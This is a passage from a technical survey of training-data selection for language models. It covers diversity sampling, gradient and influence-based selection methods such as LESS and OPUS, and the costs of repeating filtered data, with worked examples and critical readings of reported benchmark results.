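Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, use a measure that avoids comparing pairs of documents. Let z be the embedding of a candidate, and let X hold the embeddings of the n documents already chosen, one per row. The candidate's leverage score is

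zᵀ (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ z,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is high if the candidate points in a direction that few of the chosen documents share. Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, and 90% of the chosen documents point along the first axis and 10% along the second. Ignoring λ, a candidate along the first axis scores 1/0.9 = 1.1, and one along the second scores 1/0.1 = 10. Geometrically, the score measures how much the candidate would expand the volume that the chosen embeddings span.

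The method is fast because all candidates in a batch share the same inverse. On one Common Crawl collection it took about 3 hours, compared with 217 hours for DiSF, an earlier method that also spreads the selection over many directions.

Ma and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text and compared selection by leverage score with random selection and the DCLM quality filter. They measured performance on code in bits per byte, a form of loss where lower is better.

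| Web text | Average on seven language tests | Bits per byte on code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 |
| Top 40% by leverage score | 48.9 | 2.56 |
| Top 40% by quality filter | 50.2 | 2.67 |

Selecting for variety gave a small gain over random selection on the language tests, but the quality filter gave about twice as much. Leverage scores were better for code. Ma and colleagues conclude that the quality filter removes too much text related to code. But models trained on the filtered data still predicted code better than models trained on a random sample, so the filter helped with code, though less than with general language. When the researchers added a separate set of code to the training data, the methods ranked in the same order on code, but the gaps became much smaller.

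### Combining quality and variety

A method that looks only for variety can keep bad text because it is unusual. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, therefore optimise both aims together. Their method, DataMask, looks for the subset with the highest value of

λ × quality + (1 − λ) × variety,

where λ now sets the balance between the two aims. For the final data set they set it to 0.5. Quality is the average of a combined score from three filters: the DCLM classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and one that looks for pages like those Wikipedia cites. Variety is high when the chosen documents have a low average similarity to one another.

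The search starts by removing roughly the worst half of the pool by quality. It then gives each document a probability of selection, higher for better documents, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 random subsets using the current probabilities.
2. Compute the combined value of each subset.
3. Raise the probabilities of documents in subsets with above-average values, and lower those of documents in the others.

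Fan and colleagues report that this cuts the time to optimise one measure of variety by 98.9% compared with a greedy search, which took up to 78 hours for 100,000 documents. They ran it on separate groups of a million documents and selected about 1.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens from each of several data sets, and a larger model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, on 300 billion.

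| Data set | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, unfiltered | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| FineWeb after SemDeDup | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| FineWeb, DCLM filter | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| DataMask selection | 48.1 | 52.6 |

The scores are averages over 12 tests. Semantic deduplication on its own did worse than no selection, while DataMask did best on both models. Its lead over the best single quality filter in the table was 1.2 points on the smaller model and 0.4 on the larger. Some of that lead comes from combining three quality scores, since the combination beat FineWeb-Edu without any measure of variety. Adding a measure of variety improved the result further.

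The selection took 15 hours on 384 GPUs, compared with about two days to train the smaller model. If the selected data were used for only one model of that size, a fair comparison would train the models on the other data sets for almost a third longer. The selection time matters less if many developers use the selected data.

Fan and colleagues also tested facility location, but the formula in their paper adds up each document's similarity to all the chosen documents, instead of using only its similarity to the closest one. In the four-document example, this formula would choose A and B. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence about the usual form of facility location. The main results are not affected, because the final data set does not use this formula.

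### When variety beats a random sample

Variety methods help most when the pool is uneven and the budget is small. Suppose a pool of 50,000 examples has only 50 about chemistry. A random 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The chance falls to about 8% for a 5% sample and to less than one in a million for a 25% sample. A clustering method can ensure chemistry is included even at 1%, if those examples form their own cluster. This fits the results on Tulu 3, where the pool was varied, and on the three question sets, where random samples already covered the pool well.

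A selection method can gain little when a random subset already performs almost as well as the full data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a random quarter of a set of reasoning examples gave an average score of 69.0, while the full set and the quarter with the best-structured reasoning both gave 69.5. The researchers had predicted that selection would beat random choice by more than 2 points.

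Favoring variety also has a drawback when the model will face the same mix of tasks as the pool, because including more rare kinds of examples leaves less room for common ones, which may make up most of the test. If the rare examples are mostly spam or broken text, training on them makes the model worse, so DataMask removes low-quality documents first.

These methods can only cover differences that the embeddings capture. If correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem have nearly identical embeddings, a clustering method will treat them as interchangeable. The choice of embedding can also introduce unintended preferences. Fan and colleagues found that variety measures favoured short documents, probably because averaging over many tokens makes the embeddings of long documents more alike.

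## Selecting by gradients and estimated influence

A correct and an incorrect answer to the same question can have almost identical embeddings, but they usually have very different gradients. Training on "The capital of France is Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" and lowers that of "Copenhagen", while training on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" does the opposite. Schmidt and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that found that how a method represents examples often matters more than the algorithm that chooses among them, and that gradients are generally the best representation. However, gradients take far more computation than embeddings.

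There are two kinds of gradient methods. Gradient matching selects a subset meant to update the model as the whole pool would. Influence methods select examples expected to lower the loss on a target set.

### Matching the gradient of the whole pool

Tang and colleagues define gradient matching as choosing a limited number of examples, and a weight for each, to minimise

‖ sum of all n gradients − weighted sum of the chosen gradients ‖,

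where the weights are not negative and add up to n.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the pool has four examples, with gradients (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). The gradients add up to (2, 2). Choosing the first and third examples with a weight of 2 each also gives (2, 2), so a training step on these two weighted examples is the same as a step on all four. Choosing the first two examples with the same weights gives (3.8, 0.2), which moves the first parameter almost twice as far as a step on all four would, and the second only a tenth as far.

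CRAIG, which Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec introduced in 2020, assigns each example to the chosen example with the nearest gradient and weights each chosen example by the number assigned to it. The total distance between the examples and their representatives is an upper limit on the matching error, and CRAIG reduces this distance with the greedy facility-location method. In the example, the total distance is 0.28, but the true error is zero because the two differences cancel. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues reported reaching practically the same solution up to 6 times faster for logistic regression and 3 times faster for neural networks.

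GradMatch (Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) reduces the matching error directly. It adds the example whose gradient best fits the part of the training pool's gradient sum not yet matched, recalculates all the weights, and repeats. It can match the gradient of a validation set instead of the training pool's, which makes it similar to the influence methods.

A match holds only for the parameters at which the developer computed the gradients. Suppose the model trains on (1, 0) and (0, 1) and learns the first example well enough that its gradient shrinks to (0.1, 0), while the other three gradients stay the same. The full sum is now (1.1, 2), but the weighted subset gives (0.2, 2). The model now learns little more from the first pair, although the pair's second example still has a gradient of (1, 0). This is a general risk, because a model fits the examples it trains on sooner than the ones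 they represent. CRAIG and GradMatch therefore compute new gradients and choose a new subset at intervals.

### The influence of one example

Let g_z be the gradient of a training example z and g_t the gradient of a target example. If the parameters θ move by a small amount δ, the target loss changes as

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g_t · δ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One step of plain gradient descent on z moves the parameters by δ = −η g_z, where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

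change in target loss ≈ −η (g_z · g_t).

With η at 0.5 and a target gradient of (1.2, 1), training on an example with gradient (1, 0) lowers the target loss by about 0.6. An example with gradient (−1, 0) would raise it by roughly the same amount, and one whose gradient is at right angles to the target gradient would leave it about the same.

Classical influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, answer a different question. They estimate how the target loss would change if the developer gave z slightly more weight and trained the model until it settled again. For a small extra weight ε, the estimate is

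change in target loss ≈ −ε g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Its inverse accounts for how steeply the training loss rises in each direction, since a steep rise limits how far the parameters can shift. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. The formula also assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, which large language models seldom do.

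The one-step estimate avoids the Hessian but covers the effect of only a single training step. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) extended it by adding up the one-step effects at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most influence methods for language models build on this approach.

### LESS and In2Core

A gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of 270,000 fine-tuning examples would take 3.8 million gigabytes. LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the calculation practical for instruction tuning:

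1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the others fixed. Save four checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every example's gradient for the added parameters only.
3. Compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
4. Compare the compressed gradients with those of the target examples, add up the similarities over the checkpoints, and keep the examples with the highest totals.

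At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for all four checkpoints take up about 18 gigabytes.

LESS also corrects for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most language models train with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 1). A's dot product with the target is 3 and B's is 1. If recent gradients were typically about 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, Adam shrinks A's step to (0.3, 0) and leaves B's at (0, 1). B then helps the target more than three times as much as A. LESS applies this correction to the training gradients but not to the target gradients, which describe the target loss's slope, not a step.

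Xia and colleagues tested LESS on a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, with targets such as MMLU and BBH. Training on the 5% that LESS selected scored 2 to 5 points higher than training on a random 5%, and sometimes higher than training on the full pool. Later comparisons with embedding methods that need less compute make its advantage less certain.

In2Core, also from 2024, ranks instruction examples by influence functions computed from the gradients of an already trained model. In the paper's experiments, using a few of the model's layers gave nearly the same result as using all of them, and training on the selected half of the data matched the performance of training on all of it. Since the method requires a trained model, it is more useful for reducing the compute needed for later runs than for the first.

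### Predicting influence and matching within a batch

Computing a gradient for every document takes too much compute for pretraining, so MATES (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) measures the influence of a small sample of documents and predicts it for the rest. At intervals during pretraining, it trains a copy of the current model for one step on each sampled document and records how the loss on a target set changes. A small language model is trained to predict this change from the text alone, then scores the rest of the pool for the next stage.

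Yu and colleagues pretrained models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters on C4. MATES reached a given accuracy with about half the compute of random selection, and its gain over random selection was twice that of the best earlier method. Its predictor can only learn patterns in the text, so it is likely to miss effects that depend on exactly what the model being trained has already learned.

CoLM (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient matching to save memory. Larger batches give steadier gradients but need more memory. CoLM draws a large batch, picks a small subset whose gradient is close to that of the full batch, and trains on that subset. It keeps every example from the smaller data sources, which gradient matching could easily miss. To reduce computation, it estimates gradients for a small part of the network from forward passes.

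When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on mathematics problems, CoLM halved the memory needed and did better than ordinary training with batches four times as large. An example left out of one batch can return in another, so CoLM does not aim to reduce the pool as a whole. Schmidt and colleagues suggest combining this approach with LESS, so that LESS could update its selection as the model learns. LESS now chooses its subset only once because repeating the calculation would take too much computing.

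### Choosing examples at every step

GREATS (Jiachen Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the one-step estimate to every training batch. It computes each candidate's influence on a small validation set, picks the highest-scoring example, adjusts the other scores for what that example already contributes, and repeats.

The adjustment matters because a second, nearly identical example helps less than the first. The scores use the four gradients from the matching example, the target gradient (1.2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.5. The second column subtracts a penalty for overlap with the first example chosen, whose gradient is (1, 0). The penalty is the squared learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients.

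| Example | Score on its own | Score after choosing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | chosen |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.59 | 0.365 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.51 | 0.485 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Picking the two highest individual scores would select (1, 0) and its near copy. The penalty makes (0, 1) the second choice instead, which gives the same pair as gradient matching.

The exact penalty depends on the Hessian of the target loss. Both GREATS and its successor OPUS replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. The loss of a real network curves far more in some directions than in others, so the size of the penalty is partly arbitrary. The penalty also shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls. At a rate of 0.1, the near copy in the example would still come second.

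*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that GREATS measures the wrong thing because it assumes plain gradient descent. OPUS first transforms each gradient as the optimiser would. It has versions for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes the update of a whole weight matrix at once. Both versions hold the optimiser's recent history fixed while comparing candidates, because recalculating it for each one would be too slow.

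OPUS also selects examples at random, giving those with higher scores a higher probability. At each step, it estimates the target gradient from only a few sequences (eight in the main experiments), so always taking the highest-scoring examples would fit the model to noise in that small sample.

Two shortcuts make this fast enough for pretraining. In a linear layer, the gradient from one token is found by multiplying each number in the layer's input by each number in the error signal at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, those 2,000 numbers determine all one million entries in the gradient. OPUS works directly from the inputs and error signals, without building the full gradient for each example.

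OPUS then compresses the result by randomly assigning the entries to 8,192 groups, giving each entry a random plus or minus sign, and adding up each group. This preserves dot products on average. OPUS also scores only 512 tokens of each sequence. Wang and colleagues report that the selection adds 4.7% to the computation, whereas a direct implementation would slow training by a factor of more than 3.5.

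### How much OPUS gains

Wang and colleagues trained two models, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb. The table gives the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The last column shows random selection with 60 billion tokens.

| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | Best fixed filter | OPUS | Random, twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
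| 774 million, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.20 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
| 1.5 billion, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 40.74 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| 774 million, Adam | 39.29 | 39.67 | 40.38 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| 1.5 billion, Adam | 40.36 | 39.25 | 40.43 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

OPUS did best at equal training length in all four rows, and in three of them it beat random selection even when random selection used twice as many tokens. GREATS did worse than random selection in three rows, but it was designed for fine-tuning, not for the setting tested here.

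The largest Muon gain depends heavily on one test. On WSC, the set of pronoun questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.54% with random data and 48.08% with OPUS. The scores fit a test of 104 questions, so the difference is 12 answers. Each question has two options, and guessing would give 50%, so OPUS improved the model from well below chance to about chance. Leaving WSC out of the average changes the order:

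| 1.5-billion-parameter model, Muon | Ten tests | Nine tests, without WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 40.74 | 41.00 |
| QuRating | 40.72 | 41.18 |
| OPUS, always taking the highest scores | 40.49 | 40.92 |
| OPUS with a standard target set | 41.03 | 41.42 |
| OPUS | 41.75 | 41.05 |

QuRating filters text using a language model's preferences between pairs of texts. It did slightly better than OPUS on the nine tests, and OPUS's lead over random selection fell from 1.46 points to 0.34.

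The smaller model's gain with Muon is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of OPUS in this setting, varying the number of candidates, the randomness and the compression. Six scored between 39.34 and 39.88, about the same as the 39.72 from randomly selected data, and the main results use the seventh. A version with half as much compression, which should estimate the dot products more accurately, scored lowest. These differences look more like chance than an effect of the settings.

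Other results are stronger. Leaving out WSC hardly changes the smaller model's 2.1-point gain with Adam. On FineWeb-Edu pages with an educational score of 3, OPUS beat random selection from the same pages by an average of 3.2 points across all ten tests and 1.5 points without WSC. It also averaged 40.1 on six tests not used to choose the target set, compared with 38.1 for random data and 39.4 for GREATS.

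Finally, Wang and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on scientific text. Training on half a billion tokens chosen by OPUS gave better results on two science benchmarks than training on 3 billion tokens without selection. Overall, the method probably helps, but how much varies greatly with the model, the optimiser and the data.

### Approximating gradients with forward passes

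GRACE, a method by Tang and colleagues, tracks the model during fine-tuning without computing full gradients. They prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that the gradient-matching error has an upper bound that depends on how far each example's representation is from that of the nearest chosen example and how large the chosen examples' errors are at the model's output. Both quantities are available after a forward pass.

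The method turns these into two scores, one for coverage and one for difficulty. The coverage score is the facility-location formula applied to the model's internal representations. The difficulty score is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which is the same quantity as EL2N. GRACE favours examples of moderate difficulty, moving towards easier ones when the budget is small and harder ones when it is large, in line with Sorscher and colleagues' theory. The preference for moderate difficulty comes from experience with noisy data. The proof does not support it, because the upper bound is lowest when the chosen examples have the smallest errors.

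To keep the scores current, GRACE links each example to its nearest neighbours in a graph. At intervals it rescores a few recently used examples. If their scores have changed enough, it recomputes a larger group, favouring examples with old scores and those that differ from their neighbours. It then uses the new scores to update neighbouring examples that it did not recompute. For instance, if an example scored 0.4 before and its only recomputed neighbour now scores 0.2, its new score is the average of the two, 0.3.

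Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of up to 7 billion parameters on MathInstruct, a set of 262,000 mathematics problems, using 10% of the usual training steps. They compared GRACE with random selection and with methods based on difficulty, coverage or gradients. GRACE had the highest average accuracy for all three models, both on tests related to the training data and on unrelated ones. None of the other methods did consistently well across the models.

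Two of the comparisons are relevant to gradient methods in general. TAGCOS, which applies GradMatch's procedure to instruction tuning, took the longest of all the methods because it computes and stores gradients for the whole training set. Recomputing a simple score, such as perplexity, before every epoch did not reliably improve results over computing it once, and sometimes made them worse, so recomputing is useful only if the score is a good guide to which examples to select.

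### Influence in MobileLLM-R2

Zhao and colleagues used what they call influence to set each source's share of an entire pretraining mixture. Their pool had more than 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources, and their budget was 1.2 trillion tokens. They grouped a sample of the text into 64 clusters and scored each candidate by how much its short runs of words overlapped with those of a target cluster. Candidates with higher scores were more likely to be accepted, and quotas were balanced across clusters. Each source's share of the accepted text became its share of the mixture.

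A full run of this procedure took about 2,000 CPU-hours, far less than training even one small model. The team then trained small models on the candidate mixtures for 50 billion tokens each and used the results to adjust the sources, filters and proportions for the next round. The final mixture was 59% general web text and 16% machine-written text that linked different subjects, such as explanations of code in ordinary language.

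The 2.5-billion-parameter model solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best of six other models with up to 7.3 billion parameters solved 15.6%.

This is weak evidence for influence methods. The score that set the mixture uses no gradients and measures no effect on a loss, so it is closer to DSIR's word counts than to LESS. Some of the quality filters, however, did use influence scores from trained proxy models. The model also learned from the predictions of a 30-billion-parameter teacher throughout pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested the machine-written text separately and found that it raised accuracy by 1.27 points on average, but they did not compare their mixture with one made without influence scores. The project shows that a score that needs little compute can organise a very large pool, but not how much that score contributed to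 the model's success.

### Known faults of influence estimates

Plain dot products favour short examples. A text's gradient is the average of the gradients of its tokens, which point in many different directions and partly cancel. If each token's gradient has a length of 1 and the directions are unrelated, the average has a length of about 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.1 for 100. A short answer can therefore score higher than a longer explanation whose gradient points in a more useful direction. LESS prevents this by comparing only the gradients' directions. The problem hardly arises in pretraining methods that cut text into sequences of equal length.

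Influence scores also assume that the effects of examples add up. OPUS and GREATS roughly correct for this within each batch, but LESS scores every example separately and can choose many redundant examples. To address this, Group-MATES, a 2025 successor to MATES, estimates the influence of groups of examples.

Every influence score depends on a target set, so, like filters tuned to benchmarks, it gives an example no credit for improving an ability missing from the target. Wang and colleagues found that using benchmark questions directly as the target gave unstable rankings, so OPUS uses about 30 million tokens of the passages in the training pool most similar to those questions. This raised the average on ten tests by 0.7 points over a standard target set, but lowered the average by 0.4 points when WSC was excluded. The gain from targeting benchmarks is therefore even less certain than the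 gain from OPUS as a whole. GradAlign, a method for reinforcement learning, compares gradients in a similar way and also needs a trusted set of target problems.

The most serious limit is the computing needed for a backward pass over the pool. Scoring a pool at four checkpoints, as LESS does, takes roughly as much computing as training on the whole pool for four epochs. This can be worthwhile if the aim is a better model, or if many later runs use the same stored gradients, but it saves no computing on a single run.

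## How much to keep and how often to repeat it

A strict filter leaves better text, but less of it. If a training run needs more tokens than the filter leaves, the developer must either repeat text or accept worse text.

The DCLM pool contains 240 trillion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion of them, or 1.6%. A widely used rule from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) is that training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, or just over five passes over DCLM-Baseline. Many developers train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 60 trillion tokens, or nearly 16 passes.

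A looser filter avoids much of this repetition. RefinedWeb's simple rules keep English pages and drop repetitive ones. They leave 24 trillion tokens of the same pool, enough to train the trillion-parameter model in a single pass.

DCLM-Baseline also contains many near copies, so a single pass already repeats some text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that near copies made up 33% of a small version of the data set and 83% of a version made from 20 times as many crawl files. Enlarging the crawl therefore adds less new text than the token count suggests.

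### What repetition costs

The best-known measurements of repetition come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023). *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* summarises them as showing that a model can make about four passes over the same data before its results fall clearly behind those from fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a developer who has to repeat data does better with a smaller model and longer training than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests.

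*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* tests whether better text can be usefully repeated more times. The gains in loss faded after a similar number of passes over C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, so although better text gives a better model, it seems to stay useful for about as many passes as ordinary text.

They then trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each, drawn from smaller and smaller samples of DCLM-Baseline. They also varied the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. The scores are averages over 22 of the DCLM tests.

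| Passes | Distinct tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual weight decay, five passes lowered the score by 1.8 points and ten lowered it by 6.1. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the drop at ten passes. The researchers suggest raising it in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which means roughly tripling it for ten, but doubling worked better in these runs.

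With this adjustment, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over the RefinedWeb text it came from, which is ten times as large. This held across the compute budgets tested. DCLM-Baseline keeps its lead over RefinedWeb through more repeats when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is high. Making the model larger without adding training tokens reduces the number of repeats over which the lead lasts, presumably because a larger model memorises the text sooner.

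The comparison includes only one pass over RefinedWeb. If text were much scarcer relative to compute, the developer could repeat RefinedWeb too. The researchers expect that a couple of passes over it would then beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

Fine-tuning on worked reasoning seems to tolerate far more repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained with either 128 passes over 400 examples or one pass over 51,200, for the same amount of training. Repeating the smaller set gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science questions. The gains stopped once the model had fully memorised the examples. Fine-tuning may tolerate more repetition because a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and is mainly learning how to set out its reasoning.

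### Repeating the best text most

A developer doesn't have to repeat every document equally often. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, worked out how to divide a training run between better and worse text. They ranked deduplicated web pages by quality and put them into six buckets: the top 5%, the next 15%, and four of 20% each. Their formula estimates how much a model learns from a mixture:

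information = the sum, over the buckets, of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K)).

Here M is the number of distinct tokens used from a bucket, R is the number of passes over them, and K is the length of the run in tokens. The density f measures the value of a token in that bucket and falls by a factor of 2.5 from each bucket to the next. The rate λ sets how fast text loses value when repeated, and it rises slowly with model size. The predicted loss is proportional to the information raised to the power −0.044.

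Suppose λ / log K is 0.1. After R passes, one more pass over the top bucket is e^(−0.1R) times as useful as the first. After about nine passes, this factor falls to 1/2.5, and a first pass over the second bucket becomes equally useful. The developer should then start to add text from the second bucket, and add text from the third only after about nine passes over the second and 18 over the top.

Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 training runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to search for the best mixtures. The table converts some of their recommendations into passes, for a source of 500 billion tokens. A value below 1 means the run uses only part of the bucket.

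| Model and length of run | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 6.6 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 19.8 | 6.6 | 0.07 |
| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 15.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The larger model should be trained on fewer repeats of the best text and more of the rest. A longer run needs more repetition and more text from the lower buckets. Even in the longest run for the larger model, nearly all the training text comes from the top 40% of the source.

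For new runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the formula predicted loss with an average error of 0.15%. But different mixtures give similar losses, so a small error doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking. Across 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to rule out poor mixtures but not to separate close ones. The search also required each bucket to supply at least as many tokens as the next one down. In both of the longer runs above, the top two buckets have almost equal shares, so this rule probably determined the split. Without it, the search might have recommended fewer passes over the top 5%.

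*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* supports unequal repetition with a more direct test. The researchers started with 280 billion tokens that contained many duplicates and trained 7-billion-parameter models for 138 billion tokens. Repeating a deduplicated set about three times gave a score of 40.4, while giving each document up to five copies, in proportion to its quality rank, gave 41.2. Repetition did not help when they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Using one copy of each of the best documents gave 46.1, and using up to four copies gave 46.0.

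### Olmo 3's upsampling curve

The developers of *Olmo 3* put the idea into practice on a pool of trillions of tokens. They first used small proxy models to decide how much of the training text should come from each of 24 web topics. Within each topic, they then used a curve to set how many copies of each document to include. For a document at quality rank x, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best, the number of copies is

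0 if x is below 0.4, and otherwise C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)).

This λ is unrelated to the one in *InfoLaw*. A program searches for values of C, p and λ that make the topic supply the right number of tokens without using any quality band more than seven times on average. The developers chose the limit of seven by experiment.

If a topic has 100 billion tokens and must supply 150 billion, the area under the curve has to be 1.5. Setting p to 2, λ to 0 and C to 20.8 meets both conditions. The worst 40% of pages are dropped, pages between the 60th and 65th percentiles appear about once, those between the 80th and 85th appear 3.8 times, and the top 5% appear 6.9 times. An ordinary filter would include every page above some cut-off the same number of times.

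To compare the two approaches, the developers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, simulating the amount of repetition in a 4.51-trillion-token run. Results are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Web text | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, 1.1 passes | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, 1.8 passes | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, 5.6 passes | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
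| Top 5%, 11.1 passes | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Upsampling curve | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Moving the cut-off made little difference, while the curve did better than every cut-off on all three kinds of test. This comparison may overstate the curve's advantage, because the developers sampled its data by a slightly different procedure. In a separate set of runs, the curve alone gave 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, still better than all four filters but by much less. Combining it with the chosen mix of topics gave 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783.

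### Looser filters for larger budgets

The best cut-off for filtering depends on the compute budget. Goyal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for models that learn to match images with captions. As the budget grows, a small, clean subset is repeated more and loses value, until a larger, less clean subset works better. They concluded that filtering should be less aggressive at large budgets, and fitted a scaling law that predicts the best cut-off for each budget.

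*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same trend in language models that saw each document only once, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. The developers of BETR, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC. The best of these was 3% for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, 10% at around 10²², and 30% at 10²³. They summarise the trend as

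percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where C is the training compute in FLOPs.

The formula and the reported percentages don't quite agree. A rise from 3% to 30% over a thousandfold increase in compute implies an exponent of one third, but the formula's exponent is 0.25, which gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 22% at 10²³, only a 5.6-fold rise. This is probably because the developers tried just four percentages. Of these, 3% is the nearest to 4%, and 30% is the nearest to 22% in proportional terms, so rounding to the tested values would exaggerate the trend. The figure for 10²³ is also an extrapolation, because the runs behind the curves stopped at 6 × 10²¹.

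The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but BETR's developers warn that a power law may not hold that far. Keeping 100% of Nemotron-CC also differs from using the raw web, because the dataset's creators had already cleaned and deduplicated it and added 1.9 trillion machine-written tokens.

The trend seems to depend on larger models as well as longer training. When BETR's developers trained a fixed-size model for longer, the best percentage to keep rose much more gradually. They also assumed an unlimited supply of text for their curves. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would need 24 passes over it, which is another reason to loosen the filter.

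### Training on the whole pool

Mohri and colleagues took the trend to its limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by asking which data set gives the best model if the developer can choose any model size and training length. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that use more computing eventually beat methods built on human judgement.

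Training on all of Common Crawl many times over is too expensive, so researchers in one study drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool and treated each as if it were the whole web. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, usually for many passes, and adjusted the weight decay for each. On the 670-million-token sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the text kept by each of five filters.

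| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

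The loss is an average over C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of machine-written texts). All three are much cleaner than the raw pool, so this measure should have favoured the filters.

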